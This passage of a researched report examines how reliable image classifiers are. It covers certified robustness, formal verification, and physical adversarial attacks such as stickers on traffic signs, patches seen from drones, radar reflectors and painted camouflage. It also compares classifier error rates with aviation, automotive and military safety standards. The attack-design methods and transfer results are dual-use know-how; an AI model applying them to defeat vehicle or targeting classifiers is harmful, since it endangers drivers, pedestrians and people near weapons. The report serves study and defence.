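Suppose the network gives the label "panda" to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. If an attacker moves the picture by a Euclidean distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r too. The share of pandas falls fastest if a flat boundary lies directly across the attacker's path. Even then, it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), with Φ the normal distribution function as before. "Panda" therefore keeps its majority for every change shorter than

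σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but they had to assume a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any boundary.

The guarantee applies to the new, smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before. The guarantee could also be wrong, because testers can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies of the image. If all N copies get the same label, a tester who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong can conclude that p is at least 0.001^(1/N). With σ = 0.5, the radius is then at most 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000.

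The network must run once for each copy, so a car that used 1,000 copies per camera frame at 30 frames a second would need 30,000 runs a second. More noise widens the radius only if the network can still recognise the noisy pictures, and noise hides detail. The CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy pictures made many mistakes at σ = 0.15, less than a third of the noise in this example.

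Smoothing suits the Euclidean norm but weakens in high dimensions under the maximum norm. When every pixel value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change grows with the square root of the number of values. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 therefore requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an image with 150,528 values. At p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.75 for the first and 5.2 for the second. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so noise of 5.2 would hide the image.

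### What a proof covers

A certified accuracy of 65% means that a verifier found proofs for small regions around 65% of the test images. The proofs do not directly cover images outside those regions. Shifting the camera sideways by one pixel can change the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255, so the next frame of a video usually lies outside the region proved for the previous frame. The operating domain of a driverless car, with all its streets, weather and people, contains vastly more images than any set of such regions.

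Engineers could run a verifier on each new image, but they would not have the correct label. The proof would then show only that small changes to the image do not alter the network's answer, which can also be true when the answer is wrong. For example, a network can be locally robust around a photograph of a pedestrian that it labels "road".

Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would require a formal rule that decides from pixel values which images show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that rule, which is why people train networks instead. Local robustness avoids the need for one by assuming that a person's label for one image also fits neighbouring images. That assumption can fail even at the standard budget, as it did for the altered CIFAR-10 pictures whose subject Bartoldson's team could no longer clearly make out. Proving that the label never changes would be no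 advantage for those pictures.

The limits are much less severe when a network has only a few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can state requirements in terms of these inputs, such as that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

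Such a requirement covers a range of situations instead of the neighbourhood of one example. It is also feasible to check, because a verifier can divide the input ranges. Halving each of five ranges creates 32 smaller problems, while halving each range of a CIFAR-10 picture would create 2³⁰⁷². When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu requirements, some checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, each within two minutes. They proved 139 and, for the other 47, found counterexamples that engineers could examine.

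Another competition task required proofs covering every possible state of a control system, such as its position and speed. The systems had two to six state variables, and the best verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six and disproving six. JASON's third premise is too pessimistic for networks like those in this task.

### Bringing images down to a few numbers

Some researchers try to give image networks the same advantage by describing changes in physical terms. In one competition task, a camera in a room moves forwards or turns slightly, and the network must keep giving the object in view the same label. Several verifiers proved this for 93 of 100 problems, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The task also lets each pixel vary separately within the range of values that the movement produces, so some of the six counterexamples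 may be images that no camera position could create.

A more ambitious approach connects an image generator to the network's input. The competition includes a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its generator draws the view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle of its nose, and two that represent other variations in the scene. The verifier treats the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs, so it can cover a continuous range of positions instead of one photograph at a time.

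Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems in this task, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The property required only that the steering command stay close to a simple formula within each small range of positions. To show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, engineers would also have to model how it moves in response to the steering commands.

The generator is the weak point, because there is no formal definition of a taxiway image and the proof relies instead on what the generator learned from its training pictures. If the generator never produces images with standing water or a parked truck, the proof does not cover a camera image that contains either.

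## Do these errors cause trouble outside the laboratory?

Most of the attacks described so far changed pixel values in an image file. Someone who wants to hide a truck from an enemy drone usually can't access that file. They can only change the truck, and they can't control the distance, angle or lighting when the camera records it.

An attacker who can break into the computer has little need for adversarial examples, so physical attacks matter most when the attacker cannot get in. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out that anyone who could alter images inside a military network could also launch more destructive attacks. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, likewise judge that ordinary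 hacking is often the more practical way to sabotage an AI system if the attacker can gain access.

### From pixels to objects

Faint changes to an image file do not carry over directly to a printed object, because the printer alters the colours and the camera blurs fine detail. Attackers therefore give up on invisibility. They design a bold pattern for a sticker, a poster or a coat of paint, and they test it on a computer under many simulated views. In symbols, they look for a pattern δ that solves

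max over δ of E [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ],

where t is a random change of size, angle or lighting, E is the average over such changes, and L is the loss, as in adversarial training. They also restrict the pattern to colours that a printer can produce.

The method works well enough for striking demonstrations. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led a network to label it a rifle. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes altering harmless signs so that a network read them as traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports fooling a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions, without access to its network. Also in 2019, the Chinese company Tencent published a video in which a small sticker on the road made a Tesla swerve (Lohn, *Hacking AI*, 2020).

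In each case the attackers chose the object and the conditions, and many later demonstrations use small models instead of real vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car with a printed film and photographed it at various distances and angles. The film fooled three groups of networks 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in simulation. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacking vehicle carried a phone screen that showed patches to a model car behind it.

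Patterns that fool a machine need not look strange to a person. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) built patterns from fixed palettes of woodland, urban or desert colours, so that they resemble ordinary military camouflage. The patterns made four versions of YOLO worse at detecting people. YOLO is a family of object detectors, networks that find objects in a scene as well as label them. The tests added the patterns to clothing in existing images, so they do not show how well printed cloth would work in the field.

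### Stickers on stop signs

The best test of physical attacks on commercial products is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024). They borrowed or rented cars of four recent models, all from leading brands in the US and all with a camera system that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. They tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

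The team did not know how the cars' networks worked, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors, called surrogates, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They reproduced three published attacks with each surrogate, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

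The cars recognized every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognized the altered sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car model. The overall success rate of the attacks was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between research networks. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against every car.

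Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that worked one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. The low speed may also have helped the cars read the signs correctly, since it gave them more time to read each one.

Part of the explanation may be that many cars store the signs they read. In three of the four models, a sign that the team displayed for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work at every moment when the car could read the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time, independently at each, it hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. A fake sign needs to work only once, so even if it works 10% of the time at each moment, it succeeds on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches.

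But memory cannot explain the whole pattern. Every attack also failed against the one car model without sign memory, and both successful attacks were against a model with it.

A misread sign also does not always change how a car drives, because the outcome depends on how the rest of the system handles the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of objects to be missed or misread had no effect on a complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. It cites other work in which patches on the road surface made an automated steering system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

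### Hiding a target from three sensors

RAND studied whether such attacks would help an army. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. People can examine only a small part of this material, so AI systems scan it and a person checks what the systems flag. The enemy wants the systems to miss the asset. The study did not cover decoys, which are meant to cause false detections.

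Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the one-step method from the panda example, varying how much information the attacker had. An attacker who lacked the network's parameters had to train a substitute network and rely on the attack transferring to the original.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
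|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing would score 10%, so keeping this network secret protected it very little, and the team judged that even the weakest attack would disrupt operations. They suggested that the attacks may have transferred so well because CIFAR-10 pictures are very similar, which makes it easy to train a close substitute. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to mimic a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

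These attacks were digital and could change every pixel. They show that an attacker does not need inside knowledge of the target model if the substitute model is similar enough to it, but not that the attacker could get a camera to capture the altered image.

**Patches seen from a drone.** To test whether an attacker could deliver patches in practice, the team attached printed ones to a Jeep and laid others along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors that analysed the video. When the team added the patches digitally to the detectors' training images, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only up to about 100 feet, where a detector might mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, since a patch covers only a sixteenth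 as many pixels at four times the distance.

Real surveillance aircraft fly much higher and further away, so the team estimated that an effective patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out patches for moving vehicles. They added that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough to track a vehicle. That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and the time between failures could be much longer.

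The trial was small, and none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps. Two had no desert scenes in their training data, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The finding about distance is still convincing because no detector can respond to a pattern that the camera does not record.

**Radar.** Radar images show metal objects as bright spots. The team simulated placing a corner reflector, a cheap piece of folded metal one foot wide, on each vehicle. The detector's score, which measures from 0 to 100 how well it finds and names vehicles, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56. An enemy might do better with a transmitter that puts false information into the radar image, but this would deceive people as well as machines and does not depend on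 a weakness in AI.

**Intercepted speech.** A network identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. An adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Cutting the rate by just 10% significantly reduced accuracy, though a listener would not notice the change. The comparison puts the adversarial attack at somewhat of a disadvantage because it was designed to fool transcription software, but the simple methods are much easier to use over a radio link.

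A patch on a roof does not fool radar, so an enemy facing a system that combines sensors would have to defeat several at once. Zhang and colleagues expect that combining sensors would usually defeat an adversarial attack, but they did not test this by building and attacking a combined system. They also warn against settling disagreements by majority vote, since two of three sensors can fail on the same object. They prefer that the system keep a record of each object over time and match new detections to that record.

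They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence uses than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide objects. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had selected their best examples.

Branches and netting are among the cheaper ways to cause such errors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a collection of photographs of seven types of camouflaged military vehicle. The vehicles were generally still easy to see, but the camouflage obscured the details that distinguish similar types.

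### An opponent with time to search

Lohn, who later co-wrote the RAND study, is more worried in *Hacking AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn argues that national security systems face well-resourced opponents who have strong reasons to look for weaknesses. Attacks also take little code or computing time. Lohn's team altered a photograph of a university building so that a network's answer changed from "castle", with 85.8% confidence, to "triceratops", with 99.9%. The program had no more than 20 lines and ran in about a second. This was a digital attack, and the team had full access to the network, which Lohn compares to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others like it.

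Attackers without a copy of the network can rely on transfer. Lohn notes that the altered photograph would probably fool other networks too, but that making them all answer "triceratops" would be harder. Transfer is therefore better suited to hiding something than to producing a specific wrong answer, since any wrong answer is enough to hide it.

The traffic-sign results support both sides. On average, transfer to real cars was poor, which suggests that a sticker not tested on the target car will usually fail. But an attacker could rent the car, try all 30 combinations and use one of the two that work every time. An army rarely has this kind of access to an enemy's drone, although it may capture one.

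Lohn writes that machine-learning flaws are more like hardware faults than ordinary software bugs, because developers often cannot patch them, and that retraining a network takes more resources than finding a new attack. Zhang and colleagues say it is often trivial to train a network against a known pattern, as they did with the radar reflectors. Both can be right, since retraining removes one known pattern but leaves the general weakness in place. The defender also has to notice the attack, and an attack that successfully hides something raises no alarm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the defender at a disadvantage.

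The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Lohn also thinks that a car that checks for crossing traffic could survive a misread stop sign, and expects protection to come from the design of the whole system. They still disagree about how often an opponent could carry out an attack in the field. RAND's evidence on this is better for distant surveillance than for close range. It also leaves out decoys, which might be easier than hiding objects. For example, if a car remembers what it has seen, faking a sign is easier than hiding a real one.

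### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

Russia's war in Ukraine provides the clearest public cases of armies altering how things look to confuse machines. In 2023 satellite photographs showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid over their wings. Some missiles find their targets by comparing sensor images with stored ones, and the tyres change an aircraft's appearance from above. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation that Russia used the tyres to confuse such missiles. But Moore, as quoted, describes the tyres' effect on models and does not mention any weapon that missed.

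In late May 2026, photographs began to show Russian trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes or swirls. A Russian military blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), and outside experts thought this likely. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, said in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the trucks no longer resemble the images used to train the drones' classifiers. There is no sign that anyone designed the stripes to exploit a particular network, so they are closer to ordinary camouflage than to an adversarial example.

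The stripes avoid one of the problems that RAND found, because they are coarse and cover the whole truck, so a camera that can make out the truck can probably make out the stripes too. However, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that the stripes make the trucks far more conspicuous to people, and that infrared cameras may be unaffected. Ukraine could also train its drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

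The paint matters more if Ukraine relies more on machines to search for targets. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article, reports that people still operate most combat drones remotely. But a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 US-made Hornet drones in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. An operator reportedly selects a target that software may have flagged, and the drone then flies to it on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises the strike. Paint could therefore save a truck by preventing the software from flagging it, but it would be less useful once a person looked at the video.

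Nobody has published figures on how often drones miss painted trucks. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until Ukraine retrains its classifiers on thousands of new images. Russia would then change the paint again. Who benefits depends on how quickly each side adapts. Moore warned that if retraining takes six months, an enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

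Both sides also use decoys. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on its airfields, probably to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Decoys are meant to cause false detections, the kind of error that RAND's study excluded.

### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which an adversarial pattern led to an injury. But perception failures have killed people even when nobody was trying to deceive the system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across the road.

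Zhang and colleagues describe the crash using the official investigation. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. The wrong labels were dangerous because, after each change, the software treated her as a new object and discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it classified her correctly, it had too little history to anticipate the need to brake. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions even when its label changes, and investigators reported that this version would have avoided the collision.

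This contrast does not show that attacks are harmless, because ordinary mistakes have had far more chances to cause harm. Cars meet unusual scenes every day, while few people have had a reason to attack one. In war many more people have a reason to fool a classifier, but an army whose classifier missed a target because of a painted pattern might never learn the cause, and would be unlikely to publish it if it did.

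## How often may a classifier be wrong?

JASON judged that classifiers' mistakes are probably intolerable in military systems, but it did not say what error rate would be tolerable. Engineers in other fields have had to specify such rates for decades, because autopilots, brakes and chemical plants sometimes fail. They assign each of a machine's functions an integrity level, which sets how rigorously a developer must guard against failure. Many standards also link each level to an approximate failure rate.

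### Tolerable failure rates

In civil aviation, the limit depends on how much harm a failure could do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these limits:

- **Minor** failures, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload: about one per 1,000 flight hours.
- **Major** failures, such as a significant loss of safety margin: one per 100,000 hours.
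- **Hazardous** failures, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers: one per 10 million hours.
- **Catastrophic** failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft: one per billion hours.

The last figure dates from the design of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted all such faults together to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than 100 ways, and divided the allowance equally among them. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe, but says it is not a target for actual accident rates.

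Car makers grade hazards from A to D under the ISO 26262 standard. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives approximate limits of one failure per million hours for level A, one per 10 million for B and C, and one per 100 million for D. An airbag that goes off for no reason is a level D hazard, while losing the rear lights on both sides is level A.

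IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, with four integrity levels. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, covers equipment in constant use. It treats any claim of less than one failure per 100,000 hours as a safety claim, and allows no claim of less than one dangerous failure per billion hours. For equipment that is needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers count failures per use instead. Lohn lists limits from one failure in 10 uses at the lowest integrity level to one in 10,000 at the highest.

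US military programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012, amended September 2023), which classifies each hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. In the standard's example figures, an "improbable" accident has a probability below one in a million, and a "remote" one between one in a million and one in 1,000. Each programme chooses the unit for these probabilities, such as a flight hour, a missile firing, a mile driven or the whole life of one item.

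### What the rates cover

Lohn's aviation figures match the FAA's, but Lohn assigns them to the software grades in DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software. The FAA applies them to failures of an aircraft's systems, and only where engineers can estimate statistically how often the cause occurs. The FAA handles design errors in complex systems separately, by requiring a disciplined development process.

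The car standard makes a similar distinction. The part of ISO 26262 on hardware development covers random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out. According to ISO, it does not address the normal performance of the electronics. If a camera's chips all work but its network labels a pedestrian "road", no hardware has failed. IEC (2022), which publishes the general industrial standard, defines safety integrity more broadly, to include dangerous failures caused by software.

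Neither DO-178C nor MIL-STD-882E assigns a probability to software errors. Lohn quotes a warning in DO-178C that nobody can quantify the likelihood of software errors as they can for random hardware failures. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense writes that estimating the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and cannot rest on historical data. It instead grades software by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has over the hardware.

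These standards therefore set no limit on a classifier's wrong labels. Lohn uses the rates only as a rough guide to the size of the problem, which is reasonable because a classifier's errors are in one way easier to count than ordinary bugs. On a fixed source of images, a classifier is wrong at a steady rate that people can estimate by sampling, whereas a bug may stay hidden until a rare combination of inputs occurs. But the estimate is valid only for that source, and the images in use may differ.

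### From failures per hour to errors per image

To compare a classifier with these limits, we need to know how many images it labels. Lohn assumes ten a second, a modest rate for a camera, which comes to 36,000 an hour. If one failure per 1,000 hours is tolerable, the error rate per image can be at most

1 / (1,000 × 36,000) ≈ 0.00000003,

or about 3 in 100 million. The stricter limits shrink this in proportion.

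| Tolerable failure rate | Where it applies | Greatest error rate at ten images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | Aviation, minor | 3 in 100 million |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | Aviation, major; the least strict limit in general industry | 3 in 10 billion |
| 1 per 10 million hours | Aviation, hazardous; cars, levels B and C | 3 in a trillion |
| 1 per 100 million hours | Cars, level D | 3 in 10 trillion |
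| 1 per billion hours | Aviation, catastrophic; the strictest limit in general industry | 3 in 100 trillion |

The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that every wrong label is a failure and that errors occur independently. Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer by a factor of millions. One example is the top row of the table, which has a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours.

Many wrong labels do no harm. A car that mistakes one kind of tree for another will drive just as well. If only one wrong label in 1,000 leads to a failure, the classifier can be wrong on 3 images in 100,000.

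Errors also come in runs, because a camera may record the same hard-to-classify object for several seconds. If each run lasts ten seconds, or 100 images, and counts as one failure, the classifier can be wrong on 3 images in a million.

The limit loosens most if the system fails only when the classifier is wrong many times in a row. Suppose the system needs to recognise an object only once in ten consecutive images. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of images, and its errors are independent, it mislabels all ten with probability p¹⁰. A run of ten images can start at 36,000 points in an hour, and the system stays within the limit even if the classifier is wrong on one image in six.

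But, as with the video frames in RAND's drone trial, errors on successive images are not independent. In the worst case, a classifier that gets an object wrong in one image gets it wrong in all ten, so the ten images are no better than one. If the system meets 100 new objects an hour, the classifier may then misjudge at most one object in 100,000. The requirement lies between one image in six and one object in 100,000, and engineers can narrow it down only by measuring how often errors persist from one image to the next.

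Errors can also add up when a system combines many labels into one decision. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a system that inspects large items by dividing a picture of each into as many as 30 patches. A classifier that labels 95% of patches correctly sounds adequate. But if one wrong patch spoils the result for the item, the chance of a wrong result is

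1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 78.5%.

To be right about 95% of items, the classifier would have to be right about 99.83% of patches. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they were concentrated in a few difficult items, fewer items would be affected. In the extreme case, where all 30 patches of an item were right or wrong together, only 5% of items would be affected. By contrast, clustered errors make a system less reliable if it depends on repeated looks at the same object.

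### How accurate are classifiers now?

When Lohn wrote in 2020, the best ImageNet networks labeled nearly 90% of pictures correctly, and for more than 95% the right label was among their top five guesses. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem before it had a testing problem.

The gap has hardly narrowed since. In Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, the best ordinary network labelled 91.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. At ten images a second, it would make 3,240 errors an hour, about 3 million times the limit in the top row of the table. ImageNet is a hard test because its categories include many similar breeds of dog. But even on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary network was 99.5% accurate, it would make 180 errors an hour. The best vision-language models still got 2% to 4% of Kelly's simple questions wrong on a single try.

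Classifiers look better if we count failures per use, though that measure is meant for equipment that seldom has to act, which describes few image classifiers. By this measure, the lowest level in IEC 61508 allows one failure in ten uses. The best networks of 2020 just missed that limit on ImageNet, and the best of 2026 just meet it.

These figures are for unaltered pictures. A 2023 survey of attacks and defences tested hundreds of combinations of the two on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, and every defence fell far short of safety standards. The survey calculated failure rates by dividing the number of wrong labels by the computing time, so a faster computer would have given the same network a higher failure rate. But the conclusion does not depend on this measure, because even the survey's figure of 99.96% accuracy on unaltered digits would mean about 14 errors an hour at ten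 images a second.

A machine containing a classifier need not fail as often as the classifier does. As Lohn points out, the standards set limits for whole functions, and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. They have long done this with human operators. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, or one in 100 at best.

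### Some mistakes cost more than others

An error rate counts every mistake equally, but a user may care far more about some than others. *How wrong is wrong?* by Manning, Pless and Szajnfarber gives the example of a classifier that helps tell friend from foe. It may confuse two types of fighter or mistake an airliner for a fighter.

Suppose one classifier identifies 98% of aircraft correctly and another identifies 99%. Over 10,000 aircraft, the first makes 200 mistakes, all of them between types of fighter. The second makes 100, but in 50 of them it labels an airliner as a fighter. Anyone deciding which aircraft to shoot at should prefer the first, although its error rate is twice as high.

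To take such differences into account, a user can give each kind of mistake a cost. Let C(i, j) be the cost of giving label j to an object that is really i, and P(i, j) the share of cases in which this happens. The average cost per case is then

Σ P(i, j) × C(i, j),

summed over all pairs of labels. The error rate is the special case in which every mistake costs 1 and every correct label costs 0.

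Manning and colleagues tested this idea on photographs of 120 dog breeds, using the genetic distance between two breeds as the severity of confusing them. The smaller of their two networks was right 76.12% of the time and the larger one 89.40%. When the larger network was wrong, it also tended to choose a more closely related breed, with an average distance of 0.390 compared with 0.431 for the smaller network. Averaged over all pictures, including those classified correctly, severity was about 60% lower for the larger network, mostly because it made fewer mistakes. The distances for its mistakes also varied slightly more, so their lower average does not mean that it had stopped making severe errors.

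Deciding how heavily to penalise each error is hard. Some breeds that look alike are only distantly related, so the genetic measure heavily penalises understandable mistakes. Many tasks have no ready-made measure, and Manning and colleagues ask, for example, what the distance between a pistol and a smartphone should be. They also trained the smaller network to avoid heavily penalised errors, but the average distance barely changed and accuracy fell by 3%.

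Costs also affect when a system should act on a label. Suppose a commander thinks that firing on a civilian aircraft is 999 times as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one. Firing then has the lower expected cost only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds

999 / (999 + 1) = 99.9%.

The commander cannot simply use the classifier's confidence as that probability, unless the classifier is well calibrated on such images.

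### When the target is rare

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of its alarms may be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. For example, an army might photograph a region and divide the pictures into 100,000 tiles, ten of which show a missile launcher. If its classifier finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles, it will produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

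| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 99% of tiles correctly, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. A program that never raised an alarm would label 99.99% of tiles correctly but find nothing. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

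How much harm 1,000 false alarms do depends on whether someone checks the alarms before acting on them. If an analyst takes ten seconds to check a tile, checking every alarm takes less than three hours, while checking every tile would take about 278 hours. If a weapon fired at every alarm without any check, it would hit about 111 places with no launcher for each launcher it hit.

### Do armies tolerate fewer errors?

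Civil aviation, which is largely commercial, has some of the strictest limits on failure anywhere. The FAA expects manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure will not occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. US military rules are more flexible. Under MIL-STD-882E, a hazard with a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 of killing someone is a "serious" risk, and officials with the right authority can accept serious and even "high" risks.

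The military limit of one in a million may be looser or stricter than the civil limit for a catastrophe, depending on the period a programme counts over. Per flight hour, it is a thousand times the civil limit. Over an aircraft's whole life of, say, 10,000 hours, it works out at one per 10 billion hours, a tenth of the civil limit. The military standard also treats a single death as catastrophic, while the FAA's definition requires at least two. The firmer difference is that the military standard lets officials weigh a risk against cost, schedule and performance.

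In Lohn's examples of aircraft integrity levels, military functions also do not always have stricter requirements than civilian ones. Autopilots, missile launch and the electronic identification of friendly aircraft are in the two strictest levels. Weapons targeting and anti-missile defence are in the next two, which Lohn links to failure rates between one per 100,000 hours and one per 1,000. The limit on a family car's airbag going off by mistake is far stricter than these rates. The levels may mostly reflect danger to the aircraft and its crew, so they do not show how much an air force cares about hitting the wrong target.

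In MIL-STD-882E, an accident is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm. Many military recognition errors do not meet this definition. If software overlooks an enemy truck, the army misses an opportunity, but usually nobody on its own side is hurt. Armed forces seldom publish the accuracy of the image recognition they use in service, so outsiders can say little about what miss rates they accept in practice.

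A high miss rate is acceptable in some tasks. In RAND's scenario, people could examine only a small part of the material that sensors collected. If analysts in the missile-launcher example look at a random 5% of the tiles, they will see 0.5 launchers on average. A classifier that missed half of the ten launchers would still point them to five.

The sector is therefore a poor guide to how much error is tolerable. The features of the particular use are more informative.

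An error rate matters more when the errors could kill people or when many people are exposed to them. For this reason, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the limit of one failure per billion hours to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

Under the car standard, the required level depends partly on whether a driver could control the fault. In a common driving situation, a potentially fatal fault is level B if almost any driver could easily control it, but level D if hardly anyone could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the required level for the same fault. Stadelmann and colleagues stress a related concern, that military decisions are often irreversible and may kill people. This applies to a weapon that fires without a check, but much less to software that suggests pictures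 for an analyst to look at.

A failure rate is an average over the situations a system encounters, and an enemy can make that average irrelevant by finding a pattern of paint that causes the classifier to fail. Lohn notes that anyone can drain a car's brake fluid, yet people do not call cars brittle, partly because laws discourage such attacks. Laws offer little protection in a war.

A tool that often fails may still be better than what people would use without it, as with the analysts who can look at only a few tiles.

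Military uses more often combine severe harm, irreversible decisions and a determined opponent, so JASON's claim tends to hold. But a driverless taxi needs a far more reliable classifier than a military search tool does if a person checks every alarm the tool raises.

### Absolute limits and human performance

A limit such as one failure per billion hours is absolute because it does not depend on how well the job was done before. Another approach is to accept a system if it does no worse than people. A system can meet one standard and fail the other, as a Swedish trial of breast screening shows.

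Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their X-ray images read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the work of reading the images by 44%.

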